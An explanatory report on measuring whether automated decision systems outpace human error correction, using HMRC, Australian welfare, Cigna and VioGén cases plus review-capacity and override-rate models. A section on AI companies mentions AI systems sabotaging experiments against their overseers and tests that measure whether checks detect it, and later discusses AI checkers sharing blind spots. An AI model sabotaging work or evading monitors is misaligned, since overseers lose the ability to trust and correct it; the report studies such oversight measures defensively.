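# Leading indicators that AI deployment has outrun an organization's ability to catch errors

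## How organizations catch errors in automated decisions

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or a case, or recommends one to an official. Governments use these systems to start and stop benefits and to identify suspected fraud, and companies use them to screen loan and job applicants. Some systems apply fixed rules written by people, while others use machine learning to derive patterns from past examples. Both kinds make mistakes, so an organization that runs one normally also has people who review its outputs, an appeals process, and records that staff can check when someone complains.

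These arrangements can find and correct only a limited number of wrong decisions in a given period. That limit is the organization's correction capacity, and buying software does not raise it. A new system may multiply the number of decisions while the appeals office keeps the same staff. The organization needs a way to tell, before a scandal, that it is automating faster than it can correct, because waiting for somebody to notice has worked poorly. The benefit scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan each ran for years.

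### The checks on one wrong decision

About 6.9 million British families receive Child Benefit, and they must generally live in the UK to qualify. In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays the benefit, began a large search for claimants who had moved abroad. The Home Office matched claimants against airline passenger data and returned the names of people who seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more. HMRC staff then opened an enquiry, immediately suspended the payment and wrote to ask for proof of residence. By October they had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. HMRC later confirmed 59% of those claims as eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). That share may be somewhat high, because HMRC had by then begun to accept confirmation by telephone without documents. HMRC told the auditors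 that it used no automated decision-making, since staff made each decision to suspend, but the process still meets the definition above because the data match recommended the cases.

If a parent in Belfast flies abroad on holiday, returns through Dublin and drives home across the land border, the passenger data show a departure but no return. What might have prevented or reversed the suspension?

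To find errors in automated decisions later, an organization needs to know what data the system had and what happened next. HMRC's first rollout used only flight data, so a return by ferry or train did not appear. Airline data also record intended journeys, so they include trips that people cancelled. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) points out that auditing logs helps only if the auditor can work out from them what happened. HMRC could not tell the auditors how many claimants had received its longest form, because staff could not easily extract the data, and it had no figure for the average time taken to reinstate a payment. The indicator to track is the share of decisions that someone could reconstruct afterwards.

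The next check is a human reviewer. In a pilot that ran from March to December 2024, experienced staff looked up each match in the payroll tax system before HMRC wrote to anyone. If the claimant still had a job in the UK, they dropped the case. This removed 12% of the matches, probably including any like the Belfast parent with an ordinary job. Experienced staff were not available in time for the full rollout, so HMRC used temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension. HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October 2025, compared with 3,656 in the entire ten-month pilot.

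An organization can measure its review process by how many cases arrive, how long each one takes, how many reviewer hours are available, and how often reviewers change the output. These numbers mean little if reviewers have no real power over the result. Manheim and Homewood describe people whose job is to approve a computation that is already settled, giving it a veneer of oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe an illusion of control in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

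An Australian case shows what a quality audit can miss. The Targeted Compliance Framework is a largely automated, rule-based system that penalizes job seekers who miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. Until April 2022, the law said that an official "must" reduce or cancel a person's payment after repeated failures without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether the penalty suited the circumstances, for instance when someone missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. Nobody changed the software, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) recounts that once an official found no reasonable excuse and recorded the failure, the system cancelled the payment automatically.

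Quality auditors re-examine finished decisions, usually a sample, and report the share that are wrong. They can mark every case correct if they make the same mistake as the software. The two agencies involved had such checks, including one for whether decisions had support in legislation. But both agencies assumed that the automatic cancellations were lawful, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the checks were unlikely to have caught them.

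After that, catching the error is up to the person affected. The Belfast parent could send in evidence, telephone, ask HMRC for a formal reconsideration, and then appeal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2024) advised Australian agencies to track appeals through trends in new cases, the active caseload, the median time to finish a case, and the rate at which decisions are overturned, settled or withdrawn. These measures leave out people who never appeal, and a missing appeal is weak evidence that the decision was right. HMRC, for example, sent claimants who had travelled to European Economic Area countries a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, and it stopped payments to those who did not reply.

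In an incident report, unlike an appeal, somebody tells the organization that a problem goes beyond one case. HMRC received such reports around the middle of October 2025, through calls from claimants and representations from members of Parliament. Australia's employment department learned of its problem by luck, when outside lawyers advising it on a separate issue raised the matter in September 2023, about 17 months after the law changed. The department took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations. Two delays are worth measuring: the time until someone in the organization knows about the problem, and the time until someone acts.

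The last step is to repair the rule, model or data behind the decision. An organization can measure how long the repair takes, how many old cases it reopens and how many of those it corrects.

### Fixing a case and fixing its cause

Reinstating the Belfast parent's payment is an individual correction. A systemic correction changes whatever produced the error, as HMRC did when it removed Northern Ireland claimants travelling to Ireland from the second rollout in March 2026. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, where a radiologist corrects one patient's report, from systemic oversight, where a designer watches results over many patients and eventually retrains the model. A tribunal ruling settles one case, but according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* it should also improve the agency's own first decisions. That improvement depends on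 someone bringing the lesson back to the agency. Otherwise, the agency could reinstate every payment within a day and still flag the same kind of traveller the following week.

Errors can be harder to notice in software's decisions than in clerks' because software repeats them consistently. If a hundred clerks each get one case in a hundred wrong, two of them will sometimes treat similar cases differently, which a supervisor can notice. A program with a wrong assumption about the Irish border makes the same mistake about every traveller who fits the pattern, so a supervisor who compares those cases will find no inconsistency. About 800 of the claimants in HMRC's first rollout lived in Northern Ireland. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warned that automated systems can apply errors "with large-scale and immediate effect".

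Errors can accumulate without a surge, though. The Australian fault caused 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, over about 27 months, or about 36 a month. Each cancellation cost the person at least four weeks of income. In a national welfare system, 36 cases a month are easy to overlook, and a manager looking only for sudden jumps in volume would have seen little sign of the fault.

Errors that share a cause can also be faster to repair. In late October 2025 HMRC trained its newer staff to run a simplified payroll check on everyone it had suspended, and by mid-November it had automatically reinstated 5,327 payments, about 22% of the total. The simplified check was laxer than the pilot's, so the original version might have spared fewer. The Australian department went case by case because, it reasoned, its compensation scheme required it to establish each person's actual loss,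 and some people would have lost their payments even if officials had used the new discretion properly. It first contacted those affected in June 2025, eleven months after the pause, and by 1 December 604 people had received about A$870,000 between them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) judged this approach unfair because people had to find old evidence to dispute a refusal or claim further losses for the government's error. The cancellations were unlawful regardless of what a proper decision would have been, and three years of delay had made the evidence harder to find.

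### Leading and lagging indicators

Chemical engineers have dealt with this kind of problem for longer. A plant can go years without an explosion while its alarms and valves decay, so counting explosions gives no useful warning. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, recommends two measurements for each important control. A leading indicator comes from routine checks that the control is working, such as the share of alarms that pass a test. A lagging indicator shows that the control's intended outcome was not achieved. The Energy Institute's *Performance indicators* (2011) instead distinguishes the two by whether they come before or after a problem occurs.

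For automated decisions, it makes sense to define leading and lagging indicators by the harm one wants to prevent. A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before serious harm is recognized, early enough to act on. A lagging indicator, such as compensation paid, changes only after the harm has occurred. HMRC, for example, had paid £3,200 to 51 claimants by April 2026, months after it had stopped the first rollout.

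Under this definition, the same number can be both a leading and a lagging indicator. When the Belfast parent calls HMRC, the money has already stopped, so the call comes too late to warn of that family's suspension. It may still come in time for families whose payments HMRC has not yet suspended. According to weekly figures from the National Audit Office, calls from claimants were 4% of active enquiries in the week of 15 September 2025, 8% the next week and 13% in the week of 29 September. After that week, HMRC opened about 14,600 more enquiries, nearly all with an immediate suspension. If the share of eligible claims in this group matched the overall share, more than 8,000 of those suspensions affected families who were entitled to the money.

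The sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, doubted that the labels "leading" and "lagging" are worth much. Hopkins sorted the safety guide's examples into three types: measures of safety activity (whether alarm tests were done on time), failures that this activity uncovers (alarms that fail a test), and failures in use (alarms that fail when needed). The guide treated the second type as leading in some places and lagging in others. On this view, a measurement should show how well the controls are working, and failures in use show this best, provided they happen often enough to give a rate. At BP's Texas City refinery, leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Although these failures had already happened, the increase was a warning, and BP had the figures before the disaster there in March 2005.

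The proviso about frequency is a serious restriction for a chemical plant but much less so for a benefits agency, where hundreds of complaints and reversed decisions can arrive every week. So the objection, if one accepts it, supports taking appeals seriously as warnings, even though each comes after someone has suffered a loss.

### Four tests for a useful indicator

A useful indicator gives early warning, which periodic audits often fail to do. The Health and Safety Executive notes that they can be too infrequent to detect rapid change. HMRC called in its internal auditors quickly, but they finished in mid-December, about six weeks after the agency had stopped opening new enquiries.

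A leading indicator also has to respond to real deterioration, and some reassuring numbers do not. Between the pilot and the rollout, the travel data went from covering the last 12 months to the last five years. HMRC had not planned this change and did not detect it at first because the share of claimants who matched stayed about the same. HMRC also pointed out that complaints had not increased, but the figures covered all Child Benefit claims, and a few thousand unhappy people are hard to see among 6.9 million families.

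Staff will learn to ignore an indicator that gives a false alarm every month. The number of calls to HMRC was bound to rise as the agency opened more enquiries, so a rise alone proved little. Dividing calls by active enquiries removes only some of that effect. The ratio had already reached 10% in the week of 11 August, on just 85 calls, and its dip to 4% in September probably came from a sudden batch of new enquiries whose recipients had not yet had time to call. It is hard to say whether the August reading was a false alarm. The payroll check had already been removed by then, so the alarm may have been real but based on too few calls to convince anybody.

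Finally, the number should be hard to improve without improving the checks themselves. Hopkins warned that once a measurement has consequences for people, they have a reason to manage the measurement. Counts of activity are the most vulnerable because a manager can train more staff by shortening the course, or close more audit actions by closing them badly, and do either in good conscience. A rate of equipment failure is harder to manipulate because understating it takes some dishonesty. Reversed decisions look like a similar measure, but an agency can reduce them by making appeals harder to lodge. A form with 70 questions could do that without anyone intending it.

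## Review workload against review capacity

HMRC moved its payroll check to the end of the process because it lacked experienced staff to run it at the start. An organization can often see such a shortage coming by comparing the review work its software creates with the hours its reviewers have. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, sets out the comparison in three quantities. V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each one needs at the depth the institution requires, and C is the reviewer time available. Reviewers can examine every output properly only if

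V × L ≤ C

If an agency's software makes 10,000 decisions a month and each needs six minutes of review, the review work comes to 1,000 hours a month. Reviewers with 1,200 hours a month between them would have 200 hours to spare.

Naito calls the condition an "uncalibrated hypothesis" about institutions. There is little doubt about the multiplication, but Naito has not estimated L or C for any real office, or the point at which overloaded reviewers start to miss errors.

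The argument also applies only to institutions that cannot control how much work arrives, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the November total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito excludes a hospital whose fixed medical staff use AI in diagnosis, because the hospital controls its caseload and may be able to add reviewers fast enough.

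Like the hospital, a benefits agency that chooses which cases to investigate is not forced to exceed its review capacity, though it can choose to, as HMRC did in its first rollout. The condition can still be used to calculate whether such an agency is overloaded, but Naito's argument that overload is inevitable does not apply.

### How long spare capacity lasts

Suppose load grows by a fixed percentage g each period, while capacity grows in a straight line, by a fraction a of its starting level. Naito proves that load overtakes capacity at a time T, where

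T = [ln(s) + ln(1 + aT)] / ln(1 + g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and s is starting capacity divided by starting load, which is 1.2 for the agency above. If the agency hires nobody, a is zero and the second term disappears. With decisions growing by 5% a month, its spare capacity lasts ln(1.2)/ln(1.05), or about 3.7 months. Adding 24 reviewer hours every month would extend that to about 6.1 months.

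Steady hiring only delays the problem, because compound growth in load eventually overtakes linear growth in staff. Naito prefers to slow the growth of load because this multiplies the time remaining, but the gain is small when little time is left. Halving the agency's growth to 2.5% a month would give it 7.4 months instead of 3.7, while doubling its review team at the start would give it almost 18. An office already close to its limit therefore gains more from new staff. It stays within capacity permanently only if load stops growing or staff grows at the same percentage rate.

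### Why the number of caught errors stays flat

Suppose that 4% of the agency's decisions are wrong (the error rate, p) and that reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones (the catch rate, d). Of the 400 wrong decisions a month, reviewers catch V × p × d, or 320, which are the only ones the agency sees, and miss V × p × (1 − d), or 80.

If the volume doubles to 20,000 decisions and the team stays the same, proper review will take 2,000 hours. The reviewers have 1,200, so they can cover 60% of the work. If the catch rate falls in proportion, it will drop from 80% to 48%. The table gives the results for this and other volumes.

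| Decisions a month | Review hours needed | Share covered | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 80% | 320 | 80 |
| 12,000 | 1,200 | 100% | 80% | 384 | 96 |
| 15,000 | 1,500 | 80% | 64% | 384 | 216 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 60% | 48% | 384 | 416 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 40% | 32% | 384 | 816 |

Caught errors stop rising at 12,000 decisions a month, when the reviewers run out of hours. Above that volume, they still do the equivalent of only 12,000 proper reviews a month, which catch 384 errors. A manager who tracks the number of corrections will see a steady figure while missed errors increase. The correction rate is even more misleading because it falls from 3.2% of decisions to 1.9%, as it would if the software had become more accurate.

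The proportional fall in the catch rate is an assumption, which holds if reviewers examine a random 60% of decisions and approve the rest unchecked. They would miss fewer errors if they chose the riskiest cases to examine, or if most mistakes were obvious within a minute or two. They would miss more if rushing made them trust the software. But any fall in the catch rate makes missed errors grow faster than volume.

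Better software offsets some of this, though not necessarily all. In an example from Naito, AI-assisted development triples the number of applications a regulator receives while better screening halves the regulator's error rate, and the number of harmful approvals still rises by half.

### Queues and the time to undo a decision

The table assumes that reviewers let decisions through when they run out of time. If they review each one properly, cases pile up instead. A queue forms even in an office with spare capacity, because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others.

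In the simplest queueing model, a single reviewer handles cases that arrive at random and take widely varying times to review. The average wait is then u/(1 − u) times the average review time, where u is utilization, the share of reviewer time that the work requires (V × L divided by C). If reviews average six minutes, the average case waits 24 minutes (4 review times) at 80% utilization and nearly two hours (19 review times) at 95%. At 100%, the queue grows without limit.

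Waits are much shorter in a large office, where several reviewers share a queue. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposal for building legal and other limits into AI agents, uses this version of the model. With eight reviewers, who together would work roughly 1,200 hours a month, the average wait is about 0.3 review times at 80% utilization and 2.1 at 95%. The wait still grows about sevenfold between those two levels, so a manager who sees short queues at 80% cannot assume that the office will cope with a little more work.

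Besanson compares the wait for review with how long someone can still undo the action without mounting costs. If the wait is longer, human review has failed, even if the procedure names a human reviewer. In one worked example, the system holds a purchasing agent's orders of €50,000 or more for up to 600 seconds while a manager decides, and cancels them if nobody answers. If unanswered orders went through instead, they would escape review whenever the reviewers were busiest.

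The share of cases that wait past the deadline is a better measurement than the average wait, which can hide failures of this test. In the single-reviewer model at 80% utilization, with reviews that take six minutes on average, the average wait is 24 minutes, but about 11% of cases wait more than an hour. If staff can undo an action only within the first hour, the reviewer reaches those cases too late.

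### What to measure

Utilization gives the earliest warning because an organization can calculate it from planned volumes before it turns the software on. The calculation requires an accurate value for L. If the agency bases L on the time its reviewers actually spend, utilization can never exceed 100%. For example, reviewers with 1,200 hours for 20,000 decisions a month can spend 3.6 minutes on each, and using 3.6 minutes as L gives a utilization of exactly 100%. The agency should instead time careful, unhurried reviews, and time them again when the mix of cases changes. To set the workload limit, Naito suggests plotting each day's workload against missed defects and later reversals, then staying below the level at which errors begin to rise.

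When reviewers keep up by hurrying, no queue forms, but the average time per case falls. A drop from 6 minutes to 3.6 is a warning, unless the cases have become easier or the reviewers have better tools. The average can also mislead, since six minutes may mean that half the cases take twelve minutes and the other half take a few seconds. Comparing similar cases and looking at the shortest reviews separately is safer.

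The share of cases that reviewers examine in full is the most direct of these measurements but also the easiest to inflate, because a reviewer can mark a case "reviewed" without reading all of it. A record of whether the reviewer opened the evidence is harder to fake.

An overloaded team may rush its reviews to meet deadlines, or review at its normal pace and let the queue grow, so either review time or queue length can look healthy by itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a guide written for the Australian government, recommends tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour and the time spent on each item, alongside planted-error tests. It also recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk, and requiring the organization to slow the system down, pause low-priority work or add reviewers when load exceeds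 it. The guide gives no figure for the maximum, so each organization has to find its own.

### Evidence that hurried review is worse review

The best evidence on time per case comes from patents. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) studied more than a million US applications decided between 2002 and 2012. When the patent office promotes an examiner to a higher pay grade, it typically cuts the time allowed for each application by 10 to 15%. The study compared each examiner's decisions before and after these promotions. Some pay rises left the time allowance unchanged, which helped separate the effect of time from that of promotion. Supervisors generally assigned applications at random within a field.

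As promotions reduced the time patent examiners had for each application, they searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the rejections that take the most work. The time allowed falls by about half between the lowest and highest grades in the comparison, and Frakes and Wasserman estimated that this raises the share of applications granted by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. The extra patents were probably weaker, because inventors whose US applications succeeded after these promotions were less likely to win patents for the same inventions in Europe and Japan.

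A patent examiner spends 19 hours on an average application, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to six-minute reviews, but its direction is more informative. US law requires examiners to grant a patent unless they can give reasons for rejecting it, and writing out those reasons takes time. Time pressure therefore pushed examiners towards granting patents, which took less work. For someone reviewing a software recommendation, accepting it is usually less work than rejecting it.

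The US health insurer Cigna used a rule-based system called PxDx to compare the diagnosis on a bill with a list of approved tests and treatments, and doctors signed the resulting denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor described clicking through 50 cases in 10 seconds. According to internal documents that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of review, compared with 20,000 hours at four minutes per claim.

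Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. Cigna (2023) said that PxDx is simple code-matching software, not AI, that it speeds up payment for common and relatively cheap procedures, and that it denies nobody care because the review happens after treatment. None of these points contradicts the 1.2-second figure. That figure does not show how many denials were wrong, but a doctor cannot read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctor's signature added almost no chance of catching a mistake. Low utilization at such a company would mean only that it had set L close to zero.

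Time targets for individual reviews can also be too short. A later report by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that allowed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Medical directors complained to a colleague that they could not do a good job in that time. Complaints like these are weaker evidence than the patent study, but a manager can hear them well before anyone has counted the wrong decisions.

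### The oversight gap at AI companies

Companies that use AI to develop AI face the same problem with their own code and experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much people carry out. The paper treats capacity as a separate quantity, because a company with enough reviewers may still skip reviews to save time or money. Naito's condition doesn't account for skipped reviews, since staying within capacity makes proper review possible but managers still have to insist on it.

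Automation could widen or narrow the gap between review workload and review capacity. AI systems can produce more work to review while the company employs fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. But AI may also free researchers to do more checking, and it may leave fuller records and make fewer errors than people do.

The most direct proposed measure is a retrospective. A company samples code and analyses that AI produced and records what review each piece received, how many defects came to light, and how long that took. If defects increase while the amount of review stays the same, the work needs more oversight than before. Chan and colleagues rate this the most laborious oversight measure for a company to set up. Researchers may disagree about what counts as a defect, people and AI often produce work together, and existing checks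 may be better at finding human mistakes than AI ones.

Other measures would take less effort. A company could track the time researchers spend reviewing AI outputs, ask how far AI shaped major decisions such as launching a training run, or list the actions that AI systems may take without human approval. The list is a useful leading indicator because the company can see it growing before anything goes wrong. Review time is harder to interpret because an increase may mean that researchers are checking more carefully or only that they have more to check, so the company should divide it by the number of outputs.

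Two further measures concern AI systems that work against their overseers. In a controlled test, the company instructs an AI system to sabotage an experiment and measures how often its checks detect the sabotage. The company also counts real attempts, though this count will be too low if some go undetected. Chan and colleagues propose all these measures but don't test whether they predict failures.

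### Can AI checkers add capacity?

The obvious remedy for a shortage of reviewers is a second AI system that checks the first. If this works, review capacity can grow as fast as an organization can buy computing power, and the workload need never exceed it. Naito objects that a checker that sometimes errs must itself be checked, so a person still has to do the work. But a person can measure the checker's accuracy on a sample of cases with known answers, as with human reviewers, instead of repeating every check. The harder problem is that the checker may fail on the same cases as the first system.

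AI checking has worked best in software security. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, a US defense research agency, in which AI systems searched for flaws without human help. They found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced acceptable repairs for 68% of those. They also discovered 18 unknown flaws in real software, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Software suits AI checking because a checker can often run the program to confirm that a flaw exists, whereas no such test can settle whether a job seeker had a reasonable excuse for missing an appointment.

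Ghanem proposes a way to measure whether a checker shares blind spots with the system it checks: divide the checker's miss rate on that system's errors by its miss rate on errors from an unrelated source. A ratio of 1 means the two fail independently. Suppose 4% of an agency's decisions are wrong and the checker misses 10% of unrelated planted errors. If the ratio is 1, the checker misses 40 wrong decisions in every 10,000 decisions. If the ratio is 3, it misses 120, even though its miss rate on planted errors is still 10%.

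Human programmers also share blind spots. In 1986 Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification, and found that they failed together more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) traces such failures partly to common training and reference materials. It also cites later work by Hatton showing that using several versions can still improve reliability when their failures are not independent.

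Language models show a similar pattern. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same factual claims. Two checkers that accept 10% and 5% of false claims would both accept the same 0.5% if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.25 between their errors, about what the study found for models' written answers, both would accept 2.1%. In the worst results, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. The tests paired each false claim with a true one, so the share would be far lower in an agency where only 4% of decisions are wrong.

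Choosing a checker from a different model family helped only a little. In one version of the test, which used the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, that share rose slightly. A checker's accuracy may therefore matter more than whether it comes from a different family.

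Gorbett and colleagues also offer a check that needs no known answers, which is to ask both models about a statement and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The method cannot detect models that consistently give the same wrong answer, so a clean result is only mildly reassuring.

Adding checkers brings diminishing returns. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked ten AI judges to pick the better of two responses. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, so together the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right 91 to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Combining strong and weak models made the panel more independent,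 but on one of the two datasets, a vote of eleven mixed judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

Using a different kind of AI does not reliably solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models and found that the two tended to err in the same places, even when the vendors supplied more capable versions. Some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters who supplied the reference answers. The study could not separate this disagreement from other causes, such as shared training.

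An AI checker can still raise capacity, especially if it spares reviewers the clear cases. The organization should estimate the checker's catch rate from real mistakes by the first system, and have people review a random sample of the decisions on which the two systems agree. For the agency with 20,000 decisions a month, a sample of 400 would take 40 of its 1,200 reviewer hours. If 2% of the agreed decisions were wrong, the sample would contain about eight errors. That would show that the checker misses some errors, but one month's sample would be too small to distinguish a 2% error rate from 3%.

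## Override rates and tests with planted errors

The override rate is the share of all system outputs that reviewers change or reject. Most organizations can calculate it from their case records with almost no effort, whereas checking a random sample of approved decisions takes reviewer time. A low rate may mean that the system is accurate or that reviewers have stopped checking the outputs.

### What the override rate measures

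Some overrides correct a wrong output, while others replace a correct output by mistake. If p is the error rate, d is the catch rate and f is the false override rate (the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change), then

override rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

With f at 1%, very different situations give almost the same override rate:

| Error rate (p) | Catch rate (d) | Override rate | Missed errors, as a share of all outputs |
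|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 4.95% | 1% |
| 10% | 40% | 4.9% | 6% |
| 20% | 20% | 4.8% | 16% |

An agency that makes 10,000 decisions a month would see 495 overrides in the first row and 490 in the second, but the number of wrong decisions that get through would rise from 100 to 600.

A rising override rate isn't necessarily a good sign either. If the software errs only 0.5% of the time and the other figures stay as in the first row, reviewers override 1.4% of outputs, and about 71% of those overrides replace a correct decision with a wrong one. Giving reviewers an override target would make this worse.

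The override rate is more useful alongside a separate measurement of the software's error rate. Reviewers override every error they catch, so the share of outputs with missed errors is at least the error rate minus the override rate. If an audit of the original outputs finds 8% wrong and reviewers override 3%, they missed errors in at least 5% of outputs. Ghanem applies this comparison to the extreme case, arguing that someone who never overrides a machine with known errors is not reviewing it.

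### Why reviewers defer to software

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. A fraud investigator makes an omission error by ignoring a suspicious claim because the software did not flag it, and a commission error by suspending an honest claimant because the software flagged the claim. If reviewers see only flagged cases, their override rate contains no information about omission errors.

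*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested how wrong AI suggestions affected 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated, so these percentages may not carry over to a tool radiologists use every day.

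Training in AI may not prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. Doctors diagnosed six cases and could choose to consult a language model. The researchers had inserted errors into the model's advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. Patel, summarizing the trial in a newsletter, gives average accuracy as 73.3% for this group and 84.9% for the other doctors. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases was about 23 percentage points lower than in the other group.

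The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the positive results came from online workers, who were doing unfamiliar tasks and had little reason to check carefully. All four negative results came from experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. But the radiologists and the Pakistani doctors showed automation bias despite their relevant expertise, so expertise seems to reduce the risk without removing it.

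### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Researchers call this the prevalence effect and have found it in radiology and airport baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51% of the cancerous ones, even though they knew the proportion in advance. As cancerous cells became more common, students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms. A reviewer looking for a few mistakes among thousands of correct outputs has a similar task, although the students were not checking a computer's answers.

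Skipping checks can also be a reasonable use of time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example where checking every line of a financial brief takes 27 minutes and a missed error loses 10 hours. A full check saves time on average only if the error rate exceeds 4.5% (27 minutes out of 600). In the paper's experiment, an AI model acting as the reviewer checked more as the stated error rate rose, though not in the way the theory predicted. In a benefits agency, most of the harm from a missed error falls on the claimant, so a reviewer who weighs only the agency's time would stop checking too soon.

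Better software can therefore make reviewers worse at catching errors. For example, if the software's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, reviewers might catch only 50% of errors instead of 80% because errors have become rare. Missed errors would then fall only by half, from 2% of outputs to 1%, even though the software makes a fifth as many errors.

### When reviewers reject almost everything

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and unusual doses, and doctors routinely dismiss these alerts. A very high dismissal rate means the alerts rarely change what doctors do, but it doesn't measure how often doctors are right to dismiss them.

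Suppose two hospitals each receive 1,000 software alerts, 900 of them unnecessary, and doctors at each hospital dismiss 900. Doctors at the first hospital dismiss 891 unnecessary alerts and 9 important ones, while those at the second dismiss 855 unnecessary alerts and 45 important ones. Both hospitals have an override rate of 90%, but the second dismisses five times as many important alerts. In the formula, an unnecessary alert is a wrong output, so the difference appears in f, which is 9% at the first hospital and 45% at the second.

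The second pattern can develop when dismissing alerts becomes a habit. To find out whether it has, a hospital can ask pharmacists to judge a random sample of dismissed alerts, and can track the most serious types separately. If the hospital then switches off the alerts that nobody needs, a fall in the override rate suggests improvement.

### Evidence from police, job centres and child protection

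Spanish police use VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a current or former partner. An officer answers a questionnaire, and a statistical formula, not machine learning, turns the answers into a risk level that determines what police protection the woman gets. Officers can raise the level, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

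The algorithm auditor Eticas (2022), in *The External Audit of the VioGén System*, took the 5% override rate as evidence that officers were delegating the decision. It also cited a suggestion that officers question the score less when they are busier. That may be so, but the rate would also be consistent with a fairly accurate tool and careful officers. The figure also predates the new assessment protocol that Spain adopted in January 2025 through the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025).

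Errors are hard to count in a system that predicts risk. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes a woman in Madrid whom the VioGén system rated as low risk in 2022. Police accepted the rating, and her husband later killed her. One such death doesn't prove the rating was wrong, because even an accurate tool will rate some future victims as low risk. An auditor has to measure the rate of later violence across many cases with the same rating, or check whether officers entered the facts correctly.

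Overrides can also make a bad decision worse. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which VioGén rated a woman as low risk and officers, without further inquiry, lowered the rating to no appreciable risk. In 2020 a Spanish court ruled against the Interior Ministry over the poor protection she received. A simple count of overrides would include this case as if it were useful oversight. An organization should record which way each override went and whether it later proved right.

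Poland's job centres show why staff may not override a system's decisions even when they have a low opinion of it. From 2014 to 2019, the centres used rule-based software that scored unemployed people's answers and sorted them into three profiles. The profile determined what help a person could apply for, and people in the third profile could apply for very little. According to HIIG's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen*, 33% of the unemployed were in the third profile, and the rules made it difficult to change someone's profile.

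In an official evaluation, 44% of job centre staff called the tool useless for their everyday work. Yet GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many treated the computer as the final decision-maker, and Eticas describes the system as acting "almost entirely unilaterally". Other staff adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person wanted, but these overrides didn't necessarily correct errors.

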